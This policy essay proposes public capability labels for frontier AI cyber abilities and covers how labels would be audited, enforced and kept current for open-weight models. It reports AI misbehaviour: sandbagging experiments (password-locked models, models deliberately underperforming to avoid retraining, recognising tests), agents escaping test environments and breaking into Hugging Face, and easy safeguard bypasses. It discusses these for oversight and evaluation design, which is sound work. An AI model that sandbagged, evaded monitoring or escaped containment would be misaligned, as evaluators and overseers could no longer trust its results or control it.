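A designation as a "covered frontier model" is in effect a capability label with one entry, and the public may never see it. There are good reasons to keep the tests behind it secret. Attackers could learn from detailed offensive tasks how to measure and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology notes. Secret tasks are also less likely to end up in training data, and secrecy lets an intelligence agency include flaws and techniques that it could never reveal.

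But a label is of little use to a company choosing a model if the company can't read it and so doesn't know which tests the government ran, what counted as a pass or how one model compared with another. Ropes & Gray warns that even developers may be unable to predict whether a model will qualify, and foreign developers may not want to hand an unreleased model to an American spy agency. A critic in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* objects that most employees at AI companies have no security clearance, so the people building a model may not know how the government judges it.

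Other governments can't use a secret label either. American allies have networks to defend and, like American companies, would benefit from the warning. Keeping the label from rivals can also be risky, because a rival that doesn't know what a model can do may assume the worst and respond to that. O'Brien, Ee and Williams suggested that governments could reassure one another about dual-use capabilities, much as members of the Biological Weapons Convention do by filing annual reports on their laboratories.

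The arguments for secrecy mostly justify hiding the tasks, not the results. Gray Swan already keeps its test questions private and publishes the scores. On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about the framework and asked for a similar split, with a public explanation of how the government would classify models and a secret annex if necessary.

Published scores from a secret test would still require a lot of trust. The NSA protects American systems, but it also breaks into foreign ones, so it may sometimes prefer that others not prepare for an attack it can use. A civilian body with security clearance could reduce this conflict of interest by deciding which results to publish.

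### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. After consulting the US government on what to disclose and when, they withheld almost all other details, including the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates.

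The warning was still useful because organisations can protect themselves without knowing how the attack works. They can switch to the post-quantum standards, a newer set of encryption methods that rest on different mathematics and that the companies stated are not affected by the weaknesses. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA had already urged operators of national security systems to speed up the switch and to make their algorithms easier to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

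However, defenders can't set priorities without the name of the algorithm. A bank that uses two older methods can't tell which to replace first. Bitcoin's users have a similar problem. Its signatures rely on elliptic curves, and the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect that kind of mathematics, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out.

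The official warnings also caused confusion. On 2 December, the NSA described the discoveries as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, reported no "immediate and widespread threat" in a joint notice, as quoted in EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Both statements could be true, since a significant threat may be years away, but readers lacked the details to reconcile them. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the conflicting warnings rattled markets.

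The joint statement contains almost none of the information a capability label needs. It does not identify any model or show how much of the work the models did and how much the researchers did. The second omission is the hardest to justify, because knowing whether a model worked alone would help governments judge how soon others could repeat the discovery, but would give an attacker little information about where the weakness lies. Withholding the method was clearly right, because the public cannot replace its encryption quickly.

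### A tiered scheme

A labelling rule could combine the better parts of these arrangements by sending each kind of finding to the people who can act on it.

| Recipient | What the developer gives them | When |
|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators | Full results, including transcripts and working methods | Within 30 days of an apparent success |
| Maintainers of affected software | The flaws in their own software, with enough detail to reproduce them | As soon as someone has confirmed each flaw |
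| Selected defenders | The types of system at risk, what an attack looks like, and early access to the model where possible | Before release |
| The public | The label: capability class, success rates, test conditions, limitations and test gaps | Before release if defenders need time to prepare, otherwise on release day |

The public label would also list the kinds of information the developer had withheld, with a date for reviewing each one. California's redaction rule requires a similar explanation but no review date.

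Publishing only the top two rows of detail would still help some attackers. Every hostile government could learn from the December statement that there was something to find in the mathematics of current encryption, and that AI models had helped to find it. For a discovery this serious, even the capability class may have to stay secret until defenders have a remedy.

Selected defenders may leak what they receive. Suppose that each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking before release, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is:

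1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking a finding, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 39% with Glasswing's 50 organisations and 70% with the 120 that Anthropic wanted. The 1% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why selected defenders should not receive working attack methods, and why a small group is safer even though it protects fewer systems.

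Whoever chooses the group that gets early access can also favour one competitor over another. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving early access to his own party's national committee and not to its opponent's. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make such favouritism harder. Including bodies that serve many small organisations, such as the companies that run hospitals' computer systems, would extend the benefit to those organisations without adding hundreds of members.

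Review dates are difficult to set. Anthropic's 135-day limit suits a flaw that a maintainer can patch, but 135 days from the cryptography statement is 19 April 2027, and even Anthropic and OpenAI may not have finished replacing their own encryption by then. Other organisations could take years. Publishing on schedule would expose them, but waiting for the slowest could keep the findings secret almost indefinitely. Someone other than the developer should therefore decide whether to extend a deadline, and should have to publish the reason for each extension.

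## How a label would be checked

Readers of a public label would have to trust test results without seeing the transcripts behind them. The label could mislead them if the developer published a false number, such as 3 successes in 10 attempts when the model had 6, or left out a finding. It could also mislead them if the developer honestly reported results from a test too weak to show what the model can do.

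An auditor can catch a false number by reading the original records or repeating the test. To catch a finding omitted from the label, the auditor needs a list of every test the developer ran. Detecting a weak test usually requires someone to test the model harder than the developer did.

### Four checks, from cheapest to most expensive

| Check | Access needed | What it can catch | What it misses |
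|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the label with the full report | The unredacted report | Copying errors; results the developer left off the label | Errors and omissions in the report itself |
| Audit the logs | Transcripts, scoring code and computing records | False scores; extra attempts that the developer did not count | Tests with no log; weak tests |
| Re-run the tests | The exact model version, scaffold, tasks and token budget | False scores; successes that depended on undisclosed help | Omitted tests; weak tests |
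| Test the helpful-only model independently | The model without safeguards, plenty of computing power, and time | Weak tests; some omitted capabilities | Anything the new testers also fail to bring out |

The easiest check is to have someone carefully read the developer's full report. This would have been worth doing for Claude Mythos Preview, because its system card described the model's escape from a secured computer, but not in the cyber section.

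If the developer has redacted the public report, the reader needs the original. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, reports that METR once read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

Auditing the logs takes longer. Transcripts show whether a success was real, which matters because automated graders sometimes count refusals as successes. Computing records can reveal attempts that the developer did not report. If a developer made thirty attempts and published only the ten in which the model did worst, the transcripts of those ten would look genuine, but the records would show about three times as much computing power as the label implied.

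An auditor who wants to re-run a test needs settings that developers seldom publish. Reuel and colleagues looked at results that both a developer and an outside organisation had reported. The outside organisations supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none.

Re-running a test also proves little when the original had few attempts. If a label lists 3 successes in 10 and an auditor gets 7 in 10, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 18% of the time if both had tested the same model in the same way (Fisher's exact test). The auditor would need 9 successes before chance became an unlikely explanation. For small tests, the original transcripts are better evidence of whether the developer told the truth.

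Independent testing of the helpful-only model costs the most, because the testers choose their own tasks and build their own scaffolds. The developer should not be able to watch the tests, because it could train its next model on the questions. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried protected hardware that lets each side keep its secrets during a test, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials involved only small, non-commercial systems.

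Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a basic audit lasting a few weeks or months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A more thorough one, in which auditors sample logs, interview staff and re-run some tests, would cost $1 million or more. These audits would cover many risks besides hacking, so checking a capability label alone should be cheaper.

Anyone who receives a helpful-only model for outside testing also needs a test environment that can contain it. OpenAI's models reached the public internet during cyber tests at two outside evaluators.

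### How many results to check

An auditor will rarely have time to check everything. Suppose a developer reports 40 test results and 4 of them are false. The auditor picks 10 at random and examines each one closely enough to expose any falsehood. All four false results escape only if they are among the 30 that the auditor leaves alone, and the chance of that is:

30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

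The auditor therefore has a 70% chance of catching at least one. Checking 20 results instead of 10 raises the chance to 95%.

Random checks are much less likely to catch a single falsified result. If only one of the 40 results is false, checking 10 gives a 25% chance of finding it, and a developer with something to hide would probably falsify the result that mattered most. An auditor should therefore always check the results in the label's summary and choose the rest at random, without telling the developer in advance which ones.

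### Catching what the developer left out

Suppose the developer ran 44 tests, left out the four most alarming results and reported the other 40 accurately. The auditor could check all 40 and find nothing wrong.

Medical researchers know that unfavourable results can go unpublished. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of antidepressants with the full list of 74 that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the 38 trials that the agency considered positive, 37 were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. No reader could have worked this out from the journals alone, but Turner's team could because the agency already had the list.

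AI developers could register their tests in the same way. Before each test, the developer would tell an outside body the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts and the token budget. A developer that registered 44 tests and reported 40 would have to account for the other four. Developers constantly run small trials during training, too many to register them all, so the rule would have to be limited to tests of the abilities on the label's fixed list.

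A dishonest developer could still run a test privately first and register it only if the result looked mild. To catch this, an auditor would have to account for all the computing power the developer uses, which Brundage and colleagues describe as technically challenging.

Registering a test also wouldn't ensure that the developer reports unexpected events. OpenAI could have registered its ExploitGym test and reported an accurate score without mentioning that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The register would need a section for such events, and developers would need to report them whether or not they affected the score.

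Cryptographic hashes, like those Anthropic published for its flaw reports, can then make changes to the records detectable. If the developer publishes the hash of each log on the day the test ends, an auditor who receives the log months later can confirm that nobody has altered it since. If a record is very short, such as a score from 0 to 10, anyone could hash all eleven possible scores and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the record before hashing it.

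A matching hash does not prove that the log was accurate or that it was the only one. A developer could hash the logs of three runs and later hand over only the one with the mildest results. If each log includes the hash of the previous one, an auditor can see whether any log in the series is missing. With both a register and hashes, a developer that wanted to change a registered result would have to falsify the log almost as soon as the test ended, before it knew which results would cause trouble.

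### Why honest tests can still understate a model

Outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model before release, and often only days, according to Brundage and colleagues. They lose some of that time to technical trouble. A developer's service may fail after hours of running, limit the number of requests, or switch to a weaker version of the model at busy times without notice. If the developer updates the model partway through, the earlier results may no longer apply. A label that names an outside evaluator should therefore state how long the evaluator had access and which version it could use.

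Sandbagging is harder to allow for. A developer could train a model to do badly on well-known tests, or a model could hold back without being trained to. Researchers have trained models to hide a dangerous skill unless the prompt contained a password, while performing normally on everything else. In other experiments, models that had read that a high score would lead to restrictions or retraining sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose.

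In an exercise that the AI Security Institute published in 2025, one team trained several models, some of them to underperform, or "sandbag", and another team could not reliably identify which ones were sandbagging. The most effective way to recover the hidden ability was to train the models briefly on correct answers, since a model that already has a skill needs very little training to show it. But some models that had not been trained to underperform improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The method also requires permission to retrain the model, which outside evaluators seldom have.

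Studies in 2025 found that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance, and some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated. In a test of offensive capabilities, a model that recognises the test might hold back because it is being watched, or attack more freely because no real company would be harmed, so the result could be too low or too high.

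Testers have often looked for signs of deliberate failure in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this method is becoming less dependable. The AI Security Institute has reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI also published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

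Much of the evidence on sandbagging comes from experiments designed to produce it. These experiments show that a model can hide an ability, but not how often models do. That possibility is still a good reason to state on a label whether testers looked for sandbagging, and how.

### Who could do the checking

| Checker | Access | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything | Its own sales and reputation depend on the result |
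| A paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Wants the developer to hire it again |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models before release, by agreement with developers | Belongs to a government that wants AI companies to invest |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models before and after release, including some without safeguards | Political pressure |
| Non-profits such as METR | Varies with each agreement | Need developers' goodwill to get access next time |

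A developer can check its own label faster than anyone else, and a separate internal team would catch many honest mistakes. But outsiders have little reason to accept a company's word alone. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example, because they think regulators let Boeing certify too much of its own work.

Auditors have a poor record when they depend on a few large clients. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a strict audit could have cost the firm its consulting income as well as the audit fee. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund or a levy on the industry could pay AI auditors instead, though they found little evidence on which would work best. For a label, the simplest safeguard would be for a regulator to choose the auditor and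 bill the developer.

Few organisations do this work yet. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, launched the non-profit AVERI in January 2026 to promote independent audits. According to The Decoder, it had by then raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal, partly from employees of leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the lowest of the four audit levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues resembles the outside testing that developers already arrange, so a label checked only at that level would add little to current practice.

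Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to carry out most audits and governments to supervise them, because governments struggle to pay and keep technical experts. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that might gain from this, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. Their argument about staffing also fits Britain badly, since they report that the AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, compared with at most 50 staff at METR and 20 at Apollo Research.

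The AI Security Institute is probably best placed to check labels at present. It has built difficult cyber tests, it publishes results for named models, and it does not need developers' fees. But it tests models with the developer's agreement, so a developer with an alarming model could decline.

CAISI has wide access to American models. Its May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also let it test models after release, and developers may give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access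 to AI models* reports that the centre had run more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models.

The public can learn very little from this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had already paused its public reports and that by November it had no permanent leader. Its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence. The administration has also declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, even though the two had reached an agreement in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). CAISI may know whether a developer's label is accurate, but that would help readers only if it were free to tell them.

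METR and similar groups have more freedom to publish, and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that they can uncover facts that would embarrass a developer. But developers decide what these groups may see and can influence what they publish. An evaluator that expects to need access to a developer's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. A law could remove much of that pressure by guaranteeing accredited evaluators access whatever they conclude.

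Until then, a label's auditor could follow a rule from financial auditing. If a company refuses to provide important records without a good reason, its auditor says so in the published opinion. A label could likewise include the line "the developer declined to provide logs". Readers would learn more from that than if the auditor said nothing.

### Security labels on household devices

Governments have already tried labelling products for security and checking the labels. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched a four-level scheme in 2020 for devices such as routers and cameras. At the two lower levels, the manufacturer declares that it meets the requirements and submits evidence. The requirements include having no universal default password, providing security updates and, at the second level, following secure design practices. For the third level, an approved laboratory also analyses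 the device's software, and for the fourth, it tries to break into the device.

The scheme is mostly voluntary, but since 2021 Singapore has required home Wi-Fi routers to meet at least the lowest level. A label lasts as long as the manufacturer supports the device, up to three years.

The useful idea for AI is that buyers can see from each level who did the checking. A small developer could publish a label marked "declared by the developer", while the developer of a model that had taken over a simulated network would need one marked "independently tested". Readers could then decide how much to trust each label, and expensive checks would go to the models that needed them most.

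Singapore has an easier job, however, because an inspector can establish whether a router has a universal default password, and the answer stays the same until the manufacturer changes the software. A laboratory that fails to get a model to attack a network establishes much less, because someone with a better scaffold might succeed the following month. The levels of an AI label should therefore describe how thoroughly someone checked the model rather than how safe it is.

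A label can stall before it reaches the shops, as the American scheme did. In March 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for wireless consumer devices. The commission conditionally approved 11 organisations to administer the label and chose UL Solutions to lead them, according to an FCC notice (2026).

In June 2025 the FCC paused the Cyber Trust Mark programme because UL Solutions, one of its administrators, had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and test sites in China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). Another administrator withdrew in August, and UL Solutions stepped down in December. The FCC chose the non-profit ioXt Alliance to replace UL Solutions in April 2026. More than two years after the programme began, FCC staff were still reviewing the first recommendations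 on how it should work, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026). The government provides no money, so the administrators must share the costs.

Nothing in this history suggests the label itself was a bad idea. The programme depended on one lead organisation, and officials investigated that organisation's foreign ties only after choosing it. An AI label would be even more exposed to this problem, because its auditors would handle models that foreign governments want to steal. A government should decide who may be an auditor before it requires any labels, and approve several so that the scheme can continue if it loses one.

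### What happens if a label is false

A check has little force if a developer loses nothing by failing it. SB 53 penalizes materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that honestly described a weak test would break no rule. California's attorney general would need the test logs to prove that a number on a label was false, and the act requires developers to keep their unredacted reports but not the logs behind them.

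A penalty for false statements also gives developers a reason to say less. A label with fixed fields would reduce this problem, because developers could not leave out a question to avoid the risk of answering it falsely.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC could use the same powers to compare a company's label with its internal results and question the people who wrote the label.

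To call a label deceptive, the FTC would have to show that it was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. That would be fairly easy if a bank bought a coding assistant wrongly labelled as unable to break into networks, but harder if the model was used to attack a hospital that had never bought it. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, only for breaking a later order.

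### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state relies on public nuisance law and on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

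The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during tests, but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two figures may not count the same kind of event, and no court has yet ruled on them. If they are comparable, the public knew of only about a third of the incidents, and checking the published 27 would not have revealed the rest.

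The state served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. It alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI denies being secretive. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. A register of tests and incidents would have made this dispute much shorter, because the state could have started from it.

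The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of the roughly 53 unpublished incidents as one violation, the total would be about $265,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but courts can count differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the state's consumer protection laws, because the company had distributed so many misleading materials about its pelvic mesh implants. A false label read by thousands of customers could also lead to large penalties.

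The state also wants court orders to change how OpenAI operates. An order to open the logs to an independent auditor might help more with checking a label than the money the state is seeking.

### Employees and outside researchers

An employee is often the only insider who can reveal an omission from a label. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who tell managers or the authorities about a breach of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include many testers, but not contractors, or engineers on other teams who happen to see the logs.

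The act's narrow definition of catastrophic risk limits this protection too. A tester who knew that a label omitted an exploit the model wrote under human direction might not be protected. If a statute required the label, however, a false label would break the law, and California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report violations to the government.

A whistleblower's evidence would be strongest if developers had to register their tests. A tester could then give a regulator the registration number of a test missing from the label, and the developer would find it much harder to dismiss the result as an informal trial.

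Outside researchers can check a label on their own by trying to get the released model to do what the label says it cannot do. They take a legal risk if the testing breaks the developer's terms of use. Since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but a company can still sue a researcher or close their account.

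*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) covers ten AI measures in seven states, four of which had become law. The measures create no liability for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbour for good-faith research with an AI model. Disclose.io, which campaigns for such protection, worries that developers with a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks will refuse more requests from legitimate researchers. It acknowledges that this is an inference, and that developers refused requests for offensive security work before the laws existed.

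Connecticut's law comes closest to a solution. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond what the owner authorised, that damages data or a system. A researcher who attacks a test network with its owner's permission is therefore not carrying out a cyberattack. But the law does not stop a developer from treating the test as misuse and blocking the researcher.

A safe harbour for checking labels could require developers not to close a researcher's account or sue them, if the researcher attacked only systems they had permission to test and reported any successful attack privately before making it public. Brundage and colleagues support similar protection for auditors who follow established good practice.

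One success by an outside researcher would show that a limitation no longer holds. It would not prove that the developer had lied, because the researcher may have used a better scaffold or a bigger budget. The developer should have to correct the label either way, and a regulator could then ask for the original logs to find out whether the developer knew from the start that the limitation was false.

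## Labels for open-weight models and models that change after release

A label that is accurate when a developer publishes it can be wrong six months later. People learn to draw more capability from the same model, and if the weights are open, they can also change the model itself.

### How a label goes out of date

Users can retrain an open-weight model. In 2025 OpenAI trained one of its own open-weight models further, which cut its refusals of unsafe requests to almost none and left its general ability largely intact. A label that counted those refusals as protection would be wrong for any copy retrained this way.

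Other people build better scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold can change a model's score fourfold, as Riegler and colleagues noted. A scaffold also performs better with a newer model. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that success rates for Cochise, a research prototype that breaks into networks, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with models released from late 2025.

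Attackers can also use more computing time on each task. In tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), results kept improving with larger token budgets, and cheap models make such budgets widely affordable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the weakest of the three, but 71 runs with it cost about as much as one with Opus 4.6.

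Finally, testers find capabilities that the developer missed or never looked for. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and reported no results on cyber benchmarks, so a label based on its published results would have listed no offensive capabilities. Twenty-two days later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that the model had probably been the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out.

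A developer that hosts its own model can replace it overnight under the same name, so it should update the label the day it makes the change. Open-weight models are easier to identify because a published file stays the same. Anyone can calculate the file's hash to confirm that it is the one the label describes.

### Describing the model without its safeguards

The label for an open-weight model should describe what the model can do with its safeguards removed, because attackers will use that version. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model, GLM-5.3, at a few thousand dollars in computing.

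Attackers may not need to spend that much. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude. The paper comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But AISI, which doesn't sell models, had a similar experience with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and the testers asked again.

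This matters more as open-weight models improve. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos 5 in June, but Moonshot published the weights of its model in November.

### OpenAI's maliciously retrained model

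Besides removing refusals, an attacker can train the model to hack better. OpenAI tried this on its own gpt-oss-120b before releasing the weights in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and more than a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then played that attacker:

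1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused.
2. They trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it a command line, security tools and a web browser. They blocked websites that contained the answers.
3. They tested it on professional-level challenges that it had not seen in training, and on five simulated networks, four of them easy.

After the extra training, scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below those of OpenAI's o3, an existing closed model. On the simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. Other methods of drawing out more ability added at most four percentage points.

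The original model never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its failures came mostly from general weaknesses such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up on promising ideas. Training on hacking puzzles did little to fix these.

Wallace and colleagues also projected that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code on their own computer might accept that many attempts, but on a live network, hundreds of failures would probably alert the defenders.

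OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" threshold for cyber capability, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). That conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

This is the best published example of how to test an open-weight model before release. It probably still understates what an attacker could do, because the researchers used a simple scaffold and their training data contained no unknown flaws in real software. They compared the cyber results only with o3, so the study does not show how gpt-oss ranked among other open models.

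The result is also a poor guide to newer models. Retraining failed in 2025 largely because the model could not stay on track during long tasks, and open-weight models have since become much better at that. A developer releasing weights today would have to repeat the experiment. The label should then give results for three versions: the model as released, the model with refusals removed, and the model after training for attack.

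Like McCaslin and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues warn against judging a model only by how little it adds to existing ones.

### Labels written by someone else

A developer cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded, but open weights let anyone re-test the developer's claims without its permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

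CAISI has evaluated several Chinese models in this way, and its reports are the closest thing so far to capability labels from someone other than the developer. CAISI (2026) covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) covers Kimi K3.

| Model | Report published | Main cyber results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | About 32% of hard capture-the-flag challenges, estimated from a sample; GPT-5.5 solved 71% |
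| GLM-5.2 | 8 July 2026, 22 days after release | 39% of the same challenges; 21% on ExploitBench, against 57% for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026, four days before the weights were due | 32% on ExploitBench, but full control in 0 of 41 tasks; took over The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.3 | 17 September 2026 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model to date |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3's zero means it never gained full control, though it did make progress. If the 41 flaws are a fair sample, its true success rate on similar flaws could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence.

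The Kimi K3 report shows how outsiders could label an open-weight model before its weights are released. Moonshot offered the model as a service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, which gave the two institutes a week to test it and publish. If developers hosted every open-weight model first, outsiders could test it and publish their results while the developer could still cancel the release of the weights.

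One strength of the design is that CAISI chose its tests before seeing DeepSeek's results, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look bad. Another is that CAISI gave every model the same scaffold and token budget. V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose, but on CAISI's tests it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek had not reported results on CAISI's hacking benchmark.

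To combine many tests, CAISI gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten:

odds of success = 10^((θ − δ)/400)

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 across all subjects and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

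A label should list a model's separate test results, even though a single score is convenient. Such a score depends on the assumption that a task that is hard for one model is hard for all of them. Kimi K3 took over a whole simulated network once but never completed a browser exploit, and a single number cannot show both results. Its cyber score was also based entirely on ExploitBench.

CAISI also made a fairly limited effort to draw out GLM-5.2's capabilities. It used a basic scaffold and allowed about a million tokens for each capture-the-flag challenge, counting most input tokens as only a fraction of a token each. It did not test any version of the model with the built-in refusals removed. That probably made little difference to the ExploitBench result, because GLM-5.2 never refused in a separate check on ten of those tasks, but it could matter for a model that refuses more. CAISI describes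 its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in showing that American models are ahead and Chinese ones are risky. Some of its tests are also private, so DeepSeek cannot check them. But AISI's separate tests also found that GLM-5.2 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, a lag of four months, and that it was further behind on simulated networks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise ranks Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2. Because the three testers have different interests, their agreement is more persuasive than any one tester's results.

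Outside testing may also have changed what Z.ai publishes. The company reported nothing on cyber for GLM-5.2. In August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the model's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench and had selected security partners evaluate it. Two weeks is too short to build safeguards that still work after the weights are released, and perhaps no period is long enough. But Z.ai gave defenders a better warning than most closed developers have.

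### Renamed models in American products

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The report found that these models are already widely used, but that much of this use is hard to track because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

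Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises the House report. One assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere reportedly built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's announcement of the inquiry, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation* (2026).

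The chairs compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid to remove. The comparison works for dependence on a supplier but poorly for offensive capability. Attackers can already get the public weights and gain nothing more from an Airbnb support assistant, so persuading Airbnb to switch models would not reduce their capabilities.

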